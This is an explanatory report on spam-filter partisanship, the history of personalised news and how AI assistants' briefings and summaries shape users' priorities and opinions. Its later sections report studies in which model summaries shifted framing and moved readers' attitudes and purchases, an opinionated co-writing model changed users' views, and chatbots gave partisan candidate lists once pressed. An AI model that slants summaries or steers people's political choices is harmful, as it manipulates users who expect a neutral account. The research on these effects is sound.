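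The evidence for unequal outcomes is good, at least for Gmail in 2020 and for WinRed mail in 2025. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, reported a similar gap in a March 2026 test by the Republican project Inbox.GOP, which says its accounts engaged equally with both parties' mail. The size of the harm is much less certain. In *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, Barrabi (2026) reports that the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell found first-time WinRed donations 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo in the summer of 2025. They estimated that 142,126 donations worth $117 million were missing, including those from an earlier slump on Outlook. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for first gifts solicited by email. Because donations fell on all three services at once, a shared cause such as a blocklist also seems more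 likely than the politics of one company.

Whether Gmail treated similar messages unequally depends on what counts as similar. Iqbal and colleagues paired Republican and Democratic emails with similar numbers of words, links and capital letters, and separately paired emails by topic. The gap in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points. But they couldn't match the emails on the senders' technical settings or on how many other users had reported them, which Google says matter a great deal. Two nearly identical appeals look alike to a reader, but they differ by a spam filter's criteria if one campaign bought its address list and the other built it from volunteers.

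Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, ran a cleaner test in 2025 by sending emails that were identical except for the donation link. Townhall reported that the version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the version with a link to ActBlue, the Democratic platform, reached the inbox. The test shows that the link made the difference, but it doesn't show that political party was the reason. Suped's *How does SURBL impact email deliverability* (2025) explains that SURBL rates the links in a message rather than its sender, so a listing for WinRed would produce this result.

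SURBL blames the campaigns' address lists. In Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025), its representative says that WinRed mail was reaching spam traps, addresses that belong to no real subscriber, so anyone who writes to them has probably harvested or bought them. In late July 2025, emails with WinRed links hit these traps at about four times the rate of ActBlue mail, according to figures that Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* takes from Krebs's reporting. The conservative commentator Erickson also blames Republican consultants for sharing and overusing lists. Still, a Republican candidate with a clean list would have suffered for what other WinRed customers did. The evidence therefore supports the claim that filters treat email differently depending on the fundraising platform, which in American politics nearly coincides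 with party. Nobody has shown that Gmail treats two senders with equally good records differently because of their politics.

User reports could produce a partisan gap even if every campaign behaved well. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that Gmail may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam. If Gmail users who dislike Republican mail report it more readily than others report Democratic mail, a rule that ignores party will still flag Republican mail more often. Google can truthfully call this rule neutral, but a Republican who wanted the mail can fairly complain that he missed it because of other people's opinions.

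There is little evidence of intent. Iqbal and colleagues said they had no reason to think any of the services had acted deliberately, and the rightward lean of Outlook and Yahoo is hard to reconcile with a bias shared across the industry. Ferguson cited a leaked video of executives upset about the 2016 election, which is evidence of their opinions but not of how the filter works. The RNC's strongest point is the timing. The study found that Gmail sent a larger share of campaign mail to spam in weeks when campaigns sent more, which might explain monthly bursts but not why the problem ended as the RNC was sending more.

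Google says its filters follow users' wishes and senders' conduct. The Washington Examiner article replies that even if every decision is legitimate, a few companies still hold unaccountable power over political communication. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since campaigns, charities and small firms all struggle to find out why their mail disappears. But Google has a reason for secrecy, because a full explanation would also tell spammers how to get through. The 2026 programme may help to show whether sending practices explain any partisan difference in filtering. If mail from verified Republican senders with few complaints still lands in spam more often than mail from similar Democrats, poor sending practices will be a much weaker explanation.

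### AI-sorted inboxes

Language models can now do more than sort mail into the inbox or the spam folder. ChatGPT can summarise new mail as it arrives, and in May 2026 Google announced AI email management and a round-the-clock personal agent for its office software, according to Newsroom America. Unlike a filter that counts words, a language model can recognise that a message matters to Ana even if it resembles nothing she has received before. It can also put that message first or reduce it to one line.

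The same trade-off between errors applies, but to far more of Ana's mail. If missing an important email is 99 times as bad as reading a useless line, her assistant should mention every email with more than a 1% chance of being important. Suppose it shows her 6 of 40 emails a day, and each of the other 34 falls just short of that 1%. The chance that at least one of those 34 is important is 1 − 0.99³⁴, or about 29%, every day. A short briefing is safe only if the assistant is extremely good at recognising unimportant emails, or if missing an important one does Ana little harm.

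Iqbal and colleagues could measure Gmail's behaviour because each email went to either the inbox or the spam folder. An AI summary may include a campaign's email but reduce it to four words at the bottom of the page, so an auditor would have to judge emphasis as well as count messages. Mistakes in a summary are also harder to correct. Gmail's spam rate for Republican emails fell to 5.3% because the researchers could see the blocked emails and move them back to the inbox, whereas Ana can't restore a paragraph if she doesn't know her assistant left it out.

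## The Daily Me prediction and the record of personalised news

In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted something close to today's AI briefings. He imagined a software agent that would read every newswire and newspaper, catch every broadcast and write a summary for a single reader. He called this kind of newspaper the Daily Me. Elon University keeps the passage in a database of early internet predictions.

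Negroponte didn't think people would want a Daily Me all the time. On Sunday afternoons, he thought, they might prefer a "Daily Us", with a crossword, bargains in the ads and stories they never knew would interest them. So he proposed a knob for turning personalisation up or down, and a slider for moving public affairs coverage to the political left or right. In another passage in the Elon University database, he predicted that software would at first filter stories by their headers (short descriptions attached to each item) and would read whole stories only in the distant future.

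### Fishwrap

Eight first-year MIT students designed an early version, Fishwrap, in a seminar in autumn 1992. According to MIT News' *Freshman publishing experiment offers made-to-order newspapers* (1994), it went online the following October and took in more than 4,000 stories a day from three news agencies. *The Daily Me* (Harper, 1997) describes how it worked. Fishwrap asked new users for their home postcode and their academic and personal interests, then searched incoming stories for matching keywords, such as "Oklahoma". It also learned from what people read. Pascal Chesnais, the project's adviser, read more about Rwanda while his sister was there during the 1994 genocide, and stories about the country moved up his page. After she left, he read fewer of them and they moved down again.

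A survey found that students worried about losing touch with events outside their own interests, so the team added a shared front page. Any user could put a story on it, and stories that too few people read moved down the page and then disappeared after 36 hours. On the day of the Oklahoma City bombing, the bombing ranked second, below a story about someone mugging Big Bird, the Sesame Street character.

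Fishwrap even did some framing through a companion program called PLUM, which added local comparisons to disaster reports. For a story about floods in China, PLUM drew the flooded area on a map of Boston, where it covered nearly all the suburbs, and calculated what the damage would cost each Bostonian. PLUM did not change the text of the agency's article.

### The arguments of Sunstein and Pariser

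The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the view that the Daily Me is a danger. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) assumes that people with many options will often pick material that makes them comfortable. Newspapers and broadcasters used to limit this effect, because someone looking for the football scores would pass a story about Somalia on the way. He also assumes that personalisation lets people avoid everything they didn't ask for. He holds that a diverse democracy needs its citizens to come across subjects and opinions they haven't chosen, and to share enough experiences to understand each other and solve problems together.

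Sunstein adds that discussion among like-minded people would make the separation worse. They tend to end up with more extreme versions of their original views, partly because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and partly because they want the group's approval. His shorter essay *Democracy and Filtering* concedes that this can be good, since it probably helped the movement to abolish slavery.

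Sunstein worried mainly about readers' own choices, while the activist Eli Pariser thought that software would choose for them. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, argues that personalised sites put each user in a "filter bubble" that nobody else shares, that she can't see and that she never decided to enter. A Fox News viewer knows roughly how the channel leans, but someone using Google doesn't know what the company has assumed about her.

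*Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) calls these two processes self-selected and pre-selected personalisation. An assistant can do both. Personalisation is self-selected when Ana, the tenant from the earlier examples, tells her assistant to skip sport, and pre-selected when the assistant drops council finance because she has never opened a story about it.

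### Do people choose agreeable news?

Many people get their news from a narrow range of sources, and they did so before software encouraged it. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read online news between March and May 2013. Most of these readers (78%) got the majority of their news from a single outlet. For readers outside the political centre, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from the other side. Readers reached about four in five news articles by going straight to an outlet's site, so habit explains most of this narrowness.

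*Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), a Reuters Institute literature review, reports that people who use partisan outlets usually see mainstream ones too, so choosing agreeable news does not necessarily mean avoiding everything else. In a 2020 survey, about 2% of people in the UK used only left-leaning news sources and about 5% used only right-leaning ones. In the United States, the two groups together made up more than 10%. Far more people consume hardly any news. About a quarter of British internet users said they looked at none online in a typical week.

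*Echo Chambers on Social Media*, a review of 55 studies, was less conclusive. All the studies with clear evidence of echo chambers had used digital records of behaviour, while those that found none had relied on self-reports. This would seriously weaken the survey figures if they were the only evidence, but studies that followed people across many websites agree with them. Records from a single platform also can't show whether a user watches the BBC. During the 2019 British election, tracking across websites found 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters in echo chambers. Sunstein was right about people's preferences, but so far most people have kept at least one source that doesn't match them.

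### Does software narrow what people see?

Flaxman and colleagues compared four routes to the news. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican. These scores ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.59 for Fox News and 0.61 for Newsmax. To measure how divided readers were, they then estimated how far apart two randomly chosen readers would typically be on this scale.

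| Route to the article | Distance, news reports | Distance, opinion pieces | Share of news reports read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% |

Search and social media were associated with more political division, especially for opinion pieces, but readers also came across more opposing views through them than on their favourite sites. Both can be true. Someone who always reads one mildly liberal paper is near the middle but sees no variety, while someone who searches may read four strongly liberal outlets and one conservative one, and so be further from the middle but see both sides. The figures also don't isolate the effect of software, because a person who searches for "obamacare" gets different articles from one who searches for "health care reform", even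 if the search engine has no data about either of them.

Audits with artificial accounts can isolate the effect of personalisation. *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) tested the German version of Google News, first by setting explicit preferences and then by giving accounts different browsing habits to learn from. Explicit preferences did not reduce diversity in the way Pariser feared, and learned ones had only small effects on the range of content. However, Google News favoured certain outlets and neglected other popular ones whatever the user's profile. *Polarisation via Search?* (Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also found that different users got similar results, mostly from a few large outlets. Artificial accounts have short histories, though, so an audit may underestimate how much a service personalises results when it has ten years of a real person's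 data.

The effect also differs between platforms. Kitchens, Johnson and Gray followed the browsing of nearly 200,000 American adults over more than four years. When people used Facebook more, they visited a wider variety of news sources but also more partisan ones. Heavier Reddit use was associated with more varied and more moderate reading, and Twitter use made little difference.

The Reuters Institute's review of many such studies concludes that algorithms lead to slightly more diverse news use, and that the few people in echo chambers mostly put themselves there. Search engines return results from outlets that users wouldn't have visited otherwise, and social media shows news to people who came for something else. But the typical British internet user visited only one online news source a week, so almost any addition would have counted as an improvement.

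Self-selection doesn't always narrow people's reading either. According to the abstract of *Automating the News*, people chose more agreeable stories when they used personalised news systems, but portals that relied on users' explicit settings exposed them to significantly more opposing views. This may be because people set these portals by subject, so a reader who ticks "politics" gets articles from both sides rather than only a favourite newspaper's view.

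### Does democracy need unchosen news?

Browsing data can show whether shared experience has disappeared, and the similar search results suggest that it mostly hadn't, but the data can't settle how much of it a democracy ought to have. It is less clear that unchosen encounters make people more moderate. The Reuters Institute's review cites American research in which like-minded content strengthened partisans' views and opposing content sometimes did too. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, cutting by about a third the like-minded content that some of them saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), they report no measurable effect on political attitudes.

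These results weaken the case for using unchosen news to cure polarisation. They have little bearing on Sunstein's simpler point that people need to know what is happening. Ana can benefit from learning from a headline that her council is nearly bankrupt, even if her politics don't change.

### Thirty years of products

By 1997 the Wall Street Journal, Time Warner and many start-ups were selling or giving away customised news, and PointCast delivered it as a screen saver. Sunstein quotes the head of Excite, a search engine, as saying that about 43% of its users had personalised their pages. But Lasica (2001), in *The second coming of personalized news*, described five years of disappointment. The big portals had more success with the content they showed everyone. In *Different Media*, a reply to Sunstein, Jacobs points out that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet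 audience in March 2001, and argues that they worked much like the general-interest media Sunstein wanted to protect.

Artifact, a news app launched in early 2023 by Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, had far better technology than earlier attempts. It learned from what people read and used AI to summarise articles and rewrite misleading headlines. In January 2024 its founders announced that they would close it because the market was too small to justify further investment.

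In Asia, heavily personalised news has been a mass product for years. ByteDance launched Toutiao in China in 2012, and within about five years it had more than 100 million daily users. Toutiao, like Artifact, inferred people's interests from their behaviour, so the method alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Attitudes may be part of the reason. In a 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute found people in much of Europe less comfortable with automated news selection than people in Asia, Latin America and Africa. It also found that 54% of under-35s were comfortable with automated selection on social media, compared with 38% of older people.

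ChatGPT Pulse, released in 2025, and the agents that followed it in 2026 are closer to Negroponte's agent than any of these products. They write the briefing themselves and cover more than news. This wider scope may help them avoid Artifact's problem, since someone who pays for help with email and errands gets the news briefing as an extra.

### Which obstacles language models remove

Early systems matched words without understanding the stories. Sheth's MIT thesis, *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering*, presented a keyword filter called Newt, which learned from users' feedback and worked best for regular, predictable interests. Sheena (1996), a Fishwrap developer, observed in the thesis *About Time for News* that few systems took account of changes in a reader's daily life. Fishwrap could show news about Finland to someone about to travel there, but only if it had information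 about the trip.

Language models largely remove these limits. A model can read a whole article on transport contracts and work out that it affects Ana's bus, even if the article never mentions her route. With access to her calendar, it can see that she is going to Finland. It can also ask her what she wants to know and why. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* gives much the same list of what generative AI adds for people seeking information: "hyper-personalization", dialogue and universality.

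AI assistants also remove much of the effort of personalising news. Fishwrap's users found it tricky to type in their details and then waited up to five minutes for a paper. Of the 650 people who had tried it by March 1994, only about 200 had used it more than once. Even by Excite's own count, most of its users had never personalised anything. Telling an assistant "less football, more about schools" takes a few seconds, and an assistant that reads a user's mail can often guess such preferences without being told.

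The wish for common news is a different kind of obstacle, because better software doesn't make people care less about what everyone else knows. It also means providers have to decide when to override a user's settings, which editors were already debating in 1997. Leah Gentry, Excite's managing editor, told Harper that she would do so if someone assassinated the president, but wasn't sure about a plane crash. Melinda McAdams, formerly of the Washington Post's online service, didn't want such alerts because she would always have other sources of news, though she would have none in a fully filtered environment.

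### Why the older findings may not carry over

The reassuring studies mostly examined weak personalisation that supplemented other news. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite an estimate that personalisation changed about 11% of Google search results, and Google News accounted for a tiny share of the reading that Flaxman and colleagues recorded. A feed that adds two outlets to someone's usual one makes her reading more varied, but these studies don't show what would happen if an assistant replaced all three. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* warned in 2016 that problems for democracy could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source of information.

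The older measures also assume that people read the original articles. Flaxman and colleagues gave every article the political score of its outlet, which makes sense when the reader sees the outlet's own words. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a conservative, a liberal and a centrist newspaper to write one paragraph about a rent law. A count of sources would make her reading look balanced, even if the paragraph gave only the landlords' side. It could also make her reading look one-sided if the assistant used a single newspaper but described both sides fairly.

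It is also uncertain whether assistants would push people apart. The citation counts described earlier show that AI systems rely heavily on a few outlets, and the audits of Google News found much the same. Millions of people could receive briefings in different words about different parts of their lives, but drawn from the same few newsrooms. They would have more news in common than Sunstein feared, but would all miss whatever those newsrooms left out.

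## How an assistant's selection and summaries shape what people think

Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, won't know that her council is close to bankruptcy if her assistant never mentions council finance. She may also come to rank money near the bottom of the town's problems. When the assistant does pass on a story, the wording may affect whom she blames. Researchers call the effect on people's priorities "agenda-setting" and the effect of presentation "framing". Both ideas long predate AI assistants, and researchers have only recently begun to test them on text written by language models.

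### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people think about, rather than what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, regardless of what politicians were saying, what the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and newscasts gave each issue. Across five broad issues, including foreign policy and law and order, major coverage correlated with voters' concern at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

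That figure rests on only five data points and pools all the voters, so it doesn't show that any individual adopted the priorities of the paper she read. It also can't show causation, because editors may have followed the public's worries, or editors and the public may both have reacted to the war in Vietnam.

*News That Matters* (1987), by Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, reports experiments testing whether news coverage of a problem causes people to consider it more important. In one of the first, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched recorded newscasts on four consecutive days. For one group, the researchers had added stories about weaknesses in American defence. That group moved defence from sixth to second place among eight national problems, while a group that saw no such stories showed no comparable rise. Viewers of the added stories also gave defence more weight when judging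 President Carter. In a later experiment, extra stories about inflation made no difference, probably because people already rated it near the top of the scale.

An assistant that picks four stories out of 200 could easily do the same, but nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with a personal assistant. Most published AI experiments keep the subject fixed and vary the text, so they test framing and persuasion rather than selection.

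### Framing

Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives a widely used definition. To frame something is to select some of its aspects and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can reverse a choice. They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600. Half read the outcomes described as lives saved, and half read them described as deaths.

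| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, but each certain option mentions only half of what would happen. When Anton Kühberger (1995) stated both halves, with 200 people saved and 400 not, the effect largely disappeared. Giving both numbers in a summary may therefore be fairer than searching for a neutral word.

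News stories are harder, because two accurate summaries usually contain different facts. Take this invented item from Ana's local paper:

> The council voted 7 to 5 on Tuesday to end the number 14 bus in June. It said it could no longer afford the route because the national government had cut its transport grant by 12% and the bus company had raised its price by 18%. About 600 people a day use the bus, a third fewer than in 2019, and many of them are going to the hospital. Residents can object until 3 May.

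Her assistant could summarise it in any of these ways:

| Summary | What comes first | Main omissions | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 14 bus, which has lost a third of its passengers since 2019, will end in June. | Falling use | The vote, the costs, the deadline | People who stopped taking the bus |
| The council has voted to scrap a bus that many people take to the hospital. Residents can object until 3 May. | The vote | The costs, falling use | The council |
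| A 12% cut in its government grant means the council can no longer afford the number 14 bus, it says. | The grant | The price rise, falling use, the deadline | The national government |

All three would pass a fact-check. Only the second tells Ana that she can do something about it, and none mentions the bus company, which raised its price by 18%.

### How often models change the tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested four language models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. The researchers also split each original into thirds and found that about 6% of summaries were clearly closer to the first third than to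 the middle. If a review praises a product before describing its faults, such a summary could underplay the faults.

The 21.86% figure calls for caution because the models, which included GPT-3.5, were small or old even in 2025, and some of the differences must be mistakes by the model that did the labelling. Tone is also a crude stand-in for framing, since a classifier could easily give all three bus summaries the same label. Most of the changes were mild. In the news interviews, fewer than 1% of summaries changed the tone from negative to positive or the reverse, and most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions.

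*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested news summaries by 27 models for framing. The models' summaries often had higher rates of framing than human-written ones, particularly on science and public health.

A summary of many texts can also mislead by making a view seem more common than it is. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble each other more than genuine ones do. An assistant that summarises "what people are saying" about Ana's bus could similarly give too much weight to 50 copies of one complaint.

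### What readers do after reading a summary

The tone study's researchers also tested whether such changes affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The university says customers were "32% more likely" to buy after reading the summaries, but the gap is 32 percentage points, so they were about 62% more likely.

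The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. In their tests on Amazon reviews, only about 1% to 2% of summaries made that switch. The experiment therefore shows that a rare failure can have a large effect, not that the average summary raises sales by that much. It also measured what people said they would buy rather than actual purchases.

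*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a preregistered 2025 experiment, covers public issues and has a much larger sample of 2,004 people. Participants looked at mock search results on one of several disputed topics. Some saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others one that stressed harms, and a control group saw none. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Their familiarity with the issue and trust in AI affected the size of the shift.

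An assistant can also influence people while they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with help from a model that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Its suggestions changed what people wrote, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. Ana may well let her assistant draft her objection to the bus decision, in which case it would supply whole paragraphs.

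Any one-sided text persuades some of its readers, whoever wrote it, and these experiments don't show that AI text is unusually persuasive. But unlike readers of a newspaper's opinion page, people who ask for a summary generally don't expect an argument.

### The effect of order

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users the same posts in different orders to isolate the effect of position. Each participant saw three lists of ten posts and picked up to three from each to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of it being picked by about 40%. If 30% of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it lower down.

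Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced them. Position also did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post.

Search results seem to work differently. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, often without their noticing. Perhaps people take the first search result to be the best answer, but the top item on a trending list to be only the most popular. If so, an assistant's briefing is more like a search page, because it is presented as putting what matters to the user first. Ana's assistant also leaves some items out entirely, whereas a post in tenth place on Reddit still had a fair chance of finding readers.

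### Plain errors

A summary can also be wrong. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC alerts into one notification, which falsely said that Luigi Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. The notification carried the BBC's name, and its other two headlines were accurate, so readers had little reason to doubt the false one. Apple said that the feature was still in testing and that it would label such summaries more clearly. In January 2025, after more errors, it suspended them for news apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning.

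The largest audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
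| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% figure behind headlines such as The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* includes answers that lacked a source and answers that the journalists found slanted or thin on context, which are problems closer to framing than to factual error. The 20% figure is the better estimate of plain error. Gemini also raised the total a great deal, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. In one answer, it treated a satirical Radio France programme as a serious source.

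The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging answers about their own subject and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use their own articles where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Still, a fifth of answers is a lot, even if the journalists were strict. OpenAI and Microsoft had said earlier that they were working on the problem of invented information.

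Those answers date from mid-2025, and assistants were already improving. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between its first study and this one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that by August 2026, popular chatbots did well on 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, although some AI summaries in search engines warranted more caution.

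### Voting information

Election rules are a harder test. They differ between states, and often between counties, and they change from one election to the next (ISD, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Before the US midterms in November 2026, a consultancy working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put real voters' questions to seven AI tools. McQue covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

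In October, 13.9% of chatbot answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy depended more on the tool than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

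Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off, because IFPG ran part of its test through the developer interface. IFPG said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR tested five chatbots using three invented New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When NPR wrote that the voter was in a hurry and pressed further, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI objected that the test set out to get a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, and that requests for advice on whom or what to vote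 for make up about 0.01% of Claude conversations in the US. Meta spoke only in general terms about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a study of real users, partly supports OpenAI's point. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Tameez reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright. Memory did change how ChatGPT built its answers, including how it cited government websites. This is one of the few audits of what an assistant tells users when it already has information about them.

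Assistants can make more mistakes in longer documents. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri.

A voter can check a deadline against an official source, although States United Democracy Center (2026) found that assistants directed people to their state's election website in fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026. There is no official source, however, that Ana could use to decide which of the three bus summaries to prefer.

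### Years of exposure

Most of the experiments above measured opinions or choices within a single session. Someone who uses an assistant every day for ten years may be affected far more, or hardly at all, depending largely on how long each effect lasts.

Suppose an assistant's framing moves Ana's opinion of her council by d points each week, and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives to the following week. Her total shift approaches:

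d / (1 − r)

If d is 1 point on a 100-point scale and half of the shift survives each week, Ana ends up 2 points from where she started. If 90% survives, she ends up 10 points away. A one-session experiment can estimate d but not r, the share of the shift that survives each week. Even d may change over time, because Ana could learn to discount her assistant's slant or come to trust it more.

The direction of the changes also matters. In Alessa and colleagues' news summaries, some texts became more negative and others less so. Random changes like these would partly cancel out in a reader's general outlook, although each story would still be distorted. A small slant that always favoured the same side would build up.

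There is some reason to doubt that effects build up. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, which ran for about three months, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found no measurable effect on political attitudes. But they changed only part of what people saw, and participants could still get news elsewhere. In a fully filtered environment, Ana would have no other source to counter the assistant's influence on her opinion.

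A long study would also have to follow software that keeps changing. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over the campaign. If assistants become nearly universal, researchers will struggle to find comparable people who don't use one.

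### What would count as a neutral summary?

Researchers and companies define neutrality in conflicting ways. Alessa and colleagues want a summary to keep the tone of its source, which means a faithful summary of a slanted article will also be slanted. The EBU's journalists asked whether an assistant had added words that imply an opinion not in the source. All three bus summaries might pass that test, because they frame the story mostly by leaving things out.

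Anthropic tests whether its models treat opposing political requests alike. In October 2026 it reported a score of 99% for three Claude models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot. The website also tried 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts on two of these models, and an outside judge rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Such a test suits requests like "argue for this policy" and "argue against it", but it is less useful for the bus story, which involves at least four parties and has no obvious mirror image.

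Another approach is to ask readers on both sides whether a text seems fair. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that replacing emotive words with milder ones did not detectably change how conservatives saw articles from the other side. Readers seemed to react to the argument's overall frame instead. A model would therefore have to rewrite the argument to satisfy them, which may annoy the outlet's regular readers and would fail a test of faithfulness to the source.

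Experts reading the same text don't fully agree on what counts as framing. When experts labelled 320 summaries for Pastorino and Moosavi, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Specifying what a summary must contain is easier. Ana could tell her assistant to always say who made a decision, what reasons they gave and how long she has to object. None of the three bus summaries follows that rule. The assistant could follow it and still leave out the hospital, by writing only that the council voted to end the number 14 in June, blaming a smaller grant and a higher price from the bus company, and that residents can object until 3 May.

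## Proposals for assistants controlled by their users

Even if Ana's assistant follows her rule for summaries, its provider can change the model or add instructions that take priority over hers. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want users to control the assistant itself. *Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) traces this idea to 1988, when the internet pioneers Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf proposed "Knowbots", programs that would move between databases on a user's behalf and protect the user's sensitive material.

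### Vendor relationship management

Companies use customer relationship management software to keep track of buyers. In 2006 the technology journalist Doc Searls started ProjectVRM to develop the reverse, vendor relationship management (VRM), which gives customers tools for dealing with companies on their own terms. His 2012 book *The Intention Economy* describes the market he hoped would follow. Sellers would respond to needs that customers stated, instead of using their behaviour to guess what they want. Ana would announce that she wants a two-bedroom flat near a bus route by March, set limits on what anyone may do with that information, and wait for landlords to reply. She would also have less to filter, since fewer companies would send her things she hadn't asked for.

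VRM stayed small for twenty years, partly because sellers gained little from reading terms that few customers sent, which gave customers little reason to send them. Stating needs and comparing terms for dozens of companies is also tedious. Searls puts more weight on power, and argues in *Hey Europe* (2026) that consent is meaningless while websites set all the rules, provide all the mechanisms and keep all the records. Companies that profit from tracking had little reason to change this.

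The project's blog, ProjectVRM, now calls personal AI the way to make VRM happen "after 20 years of waiting". It quotes a post predicting that a customer's agent will remember her dealings with every company, compare them and tell each company what she was trying to achieve. An assistant could take over this tedious work, but that wouldn't by itself give sellers a reason to accept her terms.

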